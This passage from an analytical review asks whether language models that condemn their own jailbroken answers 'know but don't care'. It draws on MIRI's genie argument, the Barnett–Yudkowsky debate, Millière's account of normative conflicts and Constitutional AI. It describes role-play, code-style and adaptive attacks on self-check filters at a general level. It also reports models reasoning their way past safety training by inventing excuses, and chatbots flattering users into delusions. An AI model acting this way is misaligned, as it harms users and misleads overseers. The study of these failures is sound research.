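The verdict directly supports only the claim that the model can label its output as harmful, and only if the model doesn't also label harmless texts that way. The model may not have recognised the harm while writing, just as someone who spots a typing error when rereading a letter may not have noticed it while typing. The model uses the same weights to write and to judge, so whatever lets it recognise the harm when judging was available when it wrote. But the same weights compute different things from different inputs, and the request for a verdict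 may prompt a computation that never took place during the writing.

Evidence about what the model represented while writing has to come from the writing process itself. *HARC*'s measurements suggest that a judge could call the answers to a role-play attack and a code-style attack equally harmful, even though only the model answering the role-play attack seems to have registered the harm at the start.

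Reasoning models also leave a written record. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on harmless reasoning tasks, reason their way around their safety training. Another model read their reasoning and marked each sentence where the reasoner "clearly understands that the request is harmful" but finds a justification for helping, such as assuming that the user is a researcher or that the scenario is fictional. The models produce these justifications without an attacker supplying them, and they mention the harm before they answer. But "clearly understands" is the marking model's interpretation. Some users really are researchers, so a sentence that looks like an excuse may be an honest but mistaken guess about the user.

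A harmful answer shows a failure to act on knowledge only if the model recognised the harm when it answered; otherwise it is more like an oversight. A refusal doesn't show that the model understood the harm either, because it may be reacting to wording that it learned to refuse in training. A better test is to change the framing of a request and check whether the model's behaviour still follows its judgment. Jailbreaks change the framing in this way, and many models then answer requests that they judge harmful.

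### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Writers on AI safety were separating understanding from caring long before today's chatbots existed. In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responded to critics who argued that an AI too stupid to understand "make people happy" would be too stupid to be dangerous. If it did understand, they said, its makers could simply tell it to do what they meant.

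Bensinger replied that a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it, an argument summed up in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A more intelligent system understands the world better, including human wishes, and uses that understanding to pursue whatever goals it has. Its makers must set its first goals while it is still weak and they don't fully understand human values. If they make a mistake, the system may later understand it perfectly but will correct it only if it already has the goal of doing so.

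Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes an analogy from a later MIRI research agenda. People have learned that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this has not turned them against contraception.

A jailbroken model that condemns its own answer looks like a small example of the same separation. Neither Bensinger nor Barnett discusses self-checks, so the comparison extends their arguments, and it fits only one part of Bensinger's. The model's behavior shows that a system can have knowledge that doesn't control its conduct, but not that the system has a goal of its own that competes with what people want. Bensinger's genie would be dangerous because it has such a goal.

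### What Barnett claims, and the replies

Barnett's argument is about value identification, the task of producing an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. He maintains that MIRI's writers expected this to be hard because human values are complex. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepts that MIRI's writers never doubted that a capable AI would understand those values.

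Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the worry with an imaginary machine that grants wishes. A man wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the machine can grant the wish in ways that leave her dead. Adding a button he can press if he regrets the result doesn't help, because a burning beam may crush him before he reaches it, and the wish would still count as granted.

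Barnett argues that language models have made this part of the problem easier. GPT-4 usually gives sensible answers when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, and he thinks its judgment is approaching an average person's. He stresses that people can read these answers, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent.

A self-check filter is a narrow version of Barnett's function, since it acts on a model's judgment of whether something is bad. Its results give his argument some support on plainly harmful text and less on disputed cases, though people would also disagree about many of those.

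Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had always expected a superintelligent system to predict human judgments well. He thinks the hard part is getting a system to prefer the right things, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, bearings that would help if the machine could work at all.

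Another commenter pointed out that a program could also find out what is good by phoning a random person, and nobody thinks this solves the problem. Others answered that the comparison is unfair because a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, raises an objection more relevant to self-checks. The pessimist argues that a powerful planner will find ways to fool a model that labels its plans, as it would fool a human. The adaptive attacks on self-check filters are a modest example, since they use searches that are far from superintelligent. The dialogue predates those experiments, and the connection is an inference. Still, a model that can describe harm accurately can clearly give a wrong verdict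 when something searches for ways around its check.

One of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. The question is fair, because "caring" has no agreed test. If caring means that a system acts on its judgment across different framings, without reminders, then jailbreaks are evidence that many models don't care. If it means having certain inner motives, a model's verdict on its own output provides hardly any evidence either way.

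A year after his post, Barnett restated his main point as the behavioural claim that language models usually do what their users mean, and don't follow instructions to a literal and disastrous extreme. This is true of jailbroken models too. They understand what the attacker wants and do it, so they fail by obeying the wrong person. The wider dispute continues in *Will We Get Alignment by Default* (2025), where Adrià Garriga-Alonso holds that models such as Claude Opus 3 are good "to their core", while his opponent thinks that current methods are too weak to scale to superintelligence.

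### Knowledge without matching action

In *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evidence from ordinary users to argue for a gap between knowledge and motivation. They describe chatbots that readily agree they should not encourage delusions and can explain how to avoid it, but then flatter users who are losing touch with reality. They compare this to a man who says such flattery is dangerous but flatters his vulnerable friends anyway, and they argue that he shouldn't be given power, whatever his reasons.

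A reported case resembles the difference between a model judging text in a fresh context and a model writing it. A chatbot had drawn a man into delusions, and he escaped partly by asking a different chatbot, which quickly recognised that the claims were baseless. New York Times journalists then tested the second chatbot and found that it could start behaving the same way over a conversation.

These cases are more relevant to motivation than jailbreaks are, because the users weren't trying to break anything. But press reports can't show how often models behave this way, and the supplement doesn't pair verdicts with behaviour systematically. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to reduce the problem, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 cut flattering replies on its targeted tests from 14.5% to under 6%. They say that such fixes would only hide the underlying weirdness, so a falling rate wouldn't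 count against their explanation, and it is hard to see what result from current models would count against it.

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that the most effective jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the norms of being helpful, honest and harmless, for example by presenting a harmful request as help with teaching. His account is close to Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. A model asked directly whether a far-fetched cover story is plausible can readily see that it isn't. Millière concludes that the model understands the situation well enough but fails to weigh the norms against each other.

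Millière contrasts this with human deliberation, using a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Keeping a promise is a duty, but preventing a serious accident can outweigh it, and a person can work out which matters more in the circumstances. Millière grants that people often respond by intuition and can be tricked, but he thinks they can stop and reconsider. In his view, training gives language models only shallow dispositions, and the one the prompt triggers most strongly determines the response.

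The largest Qwen2.5 model in the SDGO study complied with most of the requests it flagged as harmful, which is some evidence that a model can label a request harmful without caring about the harm. But some models gave far fewer harmful answers after an instruction to consider safety, so they may have some ability to weigh norms that they don't use by default.

Millière defines alignment in terms of behaviour because having moral values may require beliefs, desires or self-awareness that language models lack. His argument therefore supports the claim that understanding harm doesn't reliably govern a model's behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether a model could care about harm.

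### Training on the model's own criticism

The same mismatch also has a hopeful reading. If the model contains a usable standard of harm, developers might train its behaviour to meet that standard. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this at Anthropic before most of the work on self-checks. They started with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The training then ran as follows:

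1. The model answers a request that a crowdworker wrote to provoke harmful text.
2. An instruction in the same conversation asks the model to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. The software repeats the criticism and rewriting, each time choosing at random from a short list of written principles, called a constitution.
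5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the original requests, each paired with its final rewritten answer.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app. The model's critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its new answer advises against breaking into the wifi. The training data leave out the first answer and the critique, so the fine-tuned model learns to give the better answer straight away.

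The next stage uses reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the better one according to a principle from the constitution. These choices train a preference model, whose scores for answers become the reward. People still label answers for helpfulness, but not for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgments of harm. The researchers had told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which suits a method designed to produce refusals with explanations. Still, the result reflects people's judgments rather than the model's approval of itself.

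The instruction in step 2 assumes that the answer is harmful, so the critique is not much of a verdict. That assumption may also explain why the method works in the same conversation, where self-attribution bias would tend to make a neutral judgment more lenient. Bai and colleagues tested recognition separately with 438 pairs of answers they had written and ranked themselves. On the 221 older pairs, models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time. The other 217 were harder and mostly concerned subtler kinds of harm. Reasoning step by step helped the larger models, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion weights would match preference models trained on hundreds of thousands of human comparisons.

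Bai and colleagues also found that revisions were less harmful when the model criticised its answer first than when it rewrote the answer directly, so the critiques accounted for some of the improvement.

Constitutional AI is good evidence that a model's ability to recognise harm can help shape its behaviour. It also fits the pessimistic reading, since the original model could explain what was wrong with its answers but had written them anyway. The developers chose the principles and did the training that connected recognition to behaviour. Anthropic later built separate classifiers to guard its Claude models, which suggests it didn't consider training sufficient for the most dangerous subjects.

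### Is "harmful" just a learned label?

A judge might sort text correctly without understanding why anyone would be hurt. The word "harmful" covers many kinds of text in this research. The scoring prompt in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) groups stereotypes, help with illegal activities, unsafe advice and badly handled dark humour under a single score from 1 to 5. A model could learn which texts are usually labelled harmful, much as a spam filter learns which emails people delete.

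Some of the evidence fits this suspicion. The judges in Alloula and colleagues' study followed a new definition much better once the words "safe" and "unsafe" were removed, as though those words triggered a learned response. Self-checks also do badly on harmful content written as code, although the format doesn't change the consequences.

Other evidence suggests that the model applies the label with some understanding of harm. Bai and colleagues' starting model had no training on harm labels, yet it could give a reason for its criticism and write a better answer. Much of its grasp of harm must have come from pre-training, on text that included people's explanations of why things are wrong. People also learn the word "harmful" from examples, so learning it this way doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. Harder cases would be more informative, such as an unfamiliar harm with no typical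 vocabulary, where the judge has to work out the consequences. The usual self-check tests contain explicit texts and don't require this.

### Is a different character answering?

A chat model can write in many voices, and developers have trained it to adopt that of a helpful assistant. The pessimist in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* dismisses a model's statements about itself as role-play, because a different system prompt could make the same model claim to be a cat. He compares the model to a captured alien who learns to act in a play, and whose lines reveal little about what she will do after the show.

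If this is right, a role-play jailbreak gets the model to play a character without scruples, and the judging prompt gets it to play the conscientious assistant. The assistant condemns what the other character wrote, and there may be no single mind that knew the output was harmful while writing it. The optimist in the dialogue replies that a simulated agent is still an agent, and that the practical task is to keep the model in character. One reader went further and saw no evidence of a hidden actress with goals of her own behind the characters.

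Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly on self-judgment. It fits role-play attacks best. It fits Brown and colleagues' attack strings less naturally because they assign no role, though a string that makes a model agree might be said to create an agreeable character. Some indirect evidence comes from the 2026 study of emergently misaligned models, which misbehave broadly after narrow training. It reports that these models show some awareness of their own misbehaviour, and that this awareness shifts when further training realigns them. So a model's descriptions of itself can change when training changes the model, but a jailbreak changes only the input, so the finding may not carry over.

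Whether the same character wrote the answer and judged it may not matter much to a developer, because a harmful answer does the same damage either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads the verdict as the model admitting its own wrongdoing.

### Whose goal does a jailbroken answer serve?

Bensinger's argument concerns a system's own goals, but a jailbreak comes from someone else. If a con artist talks a bank clerk into handing over money, the clerk's later regret doesn't show that the clerk never cared about the bank. One online commenter argues similarly that a model doesn't jailbreak itself, and that an attack gives the attacker control without revealing any of the model's own aims.

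The comparison with the clerk is imperfect because a con artist succeeds by making the clerk believe something false, whereas some models flag the disguised request as harmful and still carry it out. But the model gives the verdict and the answer in separate conversations, so, unlike a clerk who saw through the trick, it may not recognize the harm while answering.

The objection also can't cover cases without an attacker. The open models in Bugaud's study helped with plain requests for surveillance, and the models in Chu and colleagues' study translated hateful texts when asked. But these models were still doing what the user wanted, while Bensinger's genie would pursue an outcome that nobody had requested. Finding a model like that would take a different experiment, in which the model has something to gain by ignoring its own verdict and no user is asking it to.
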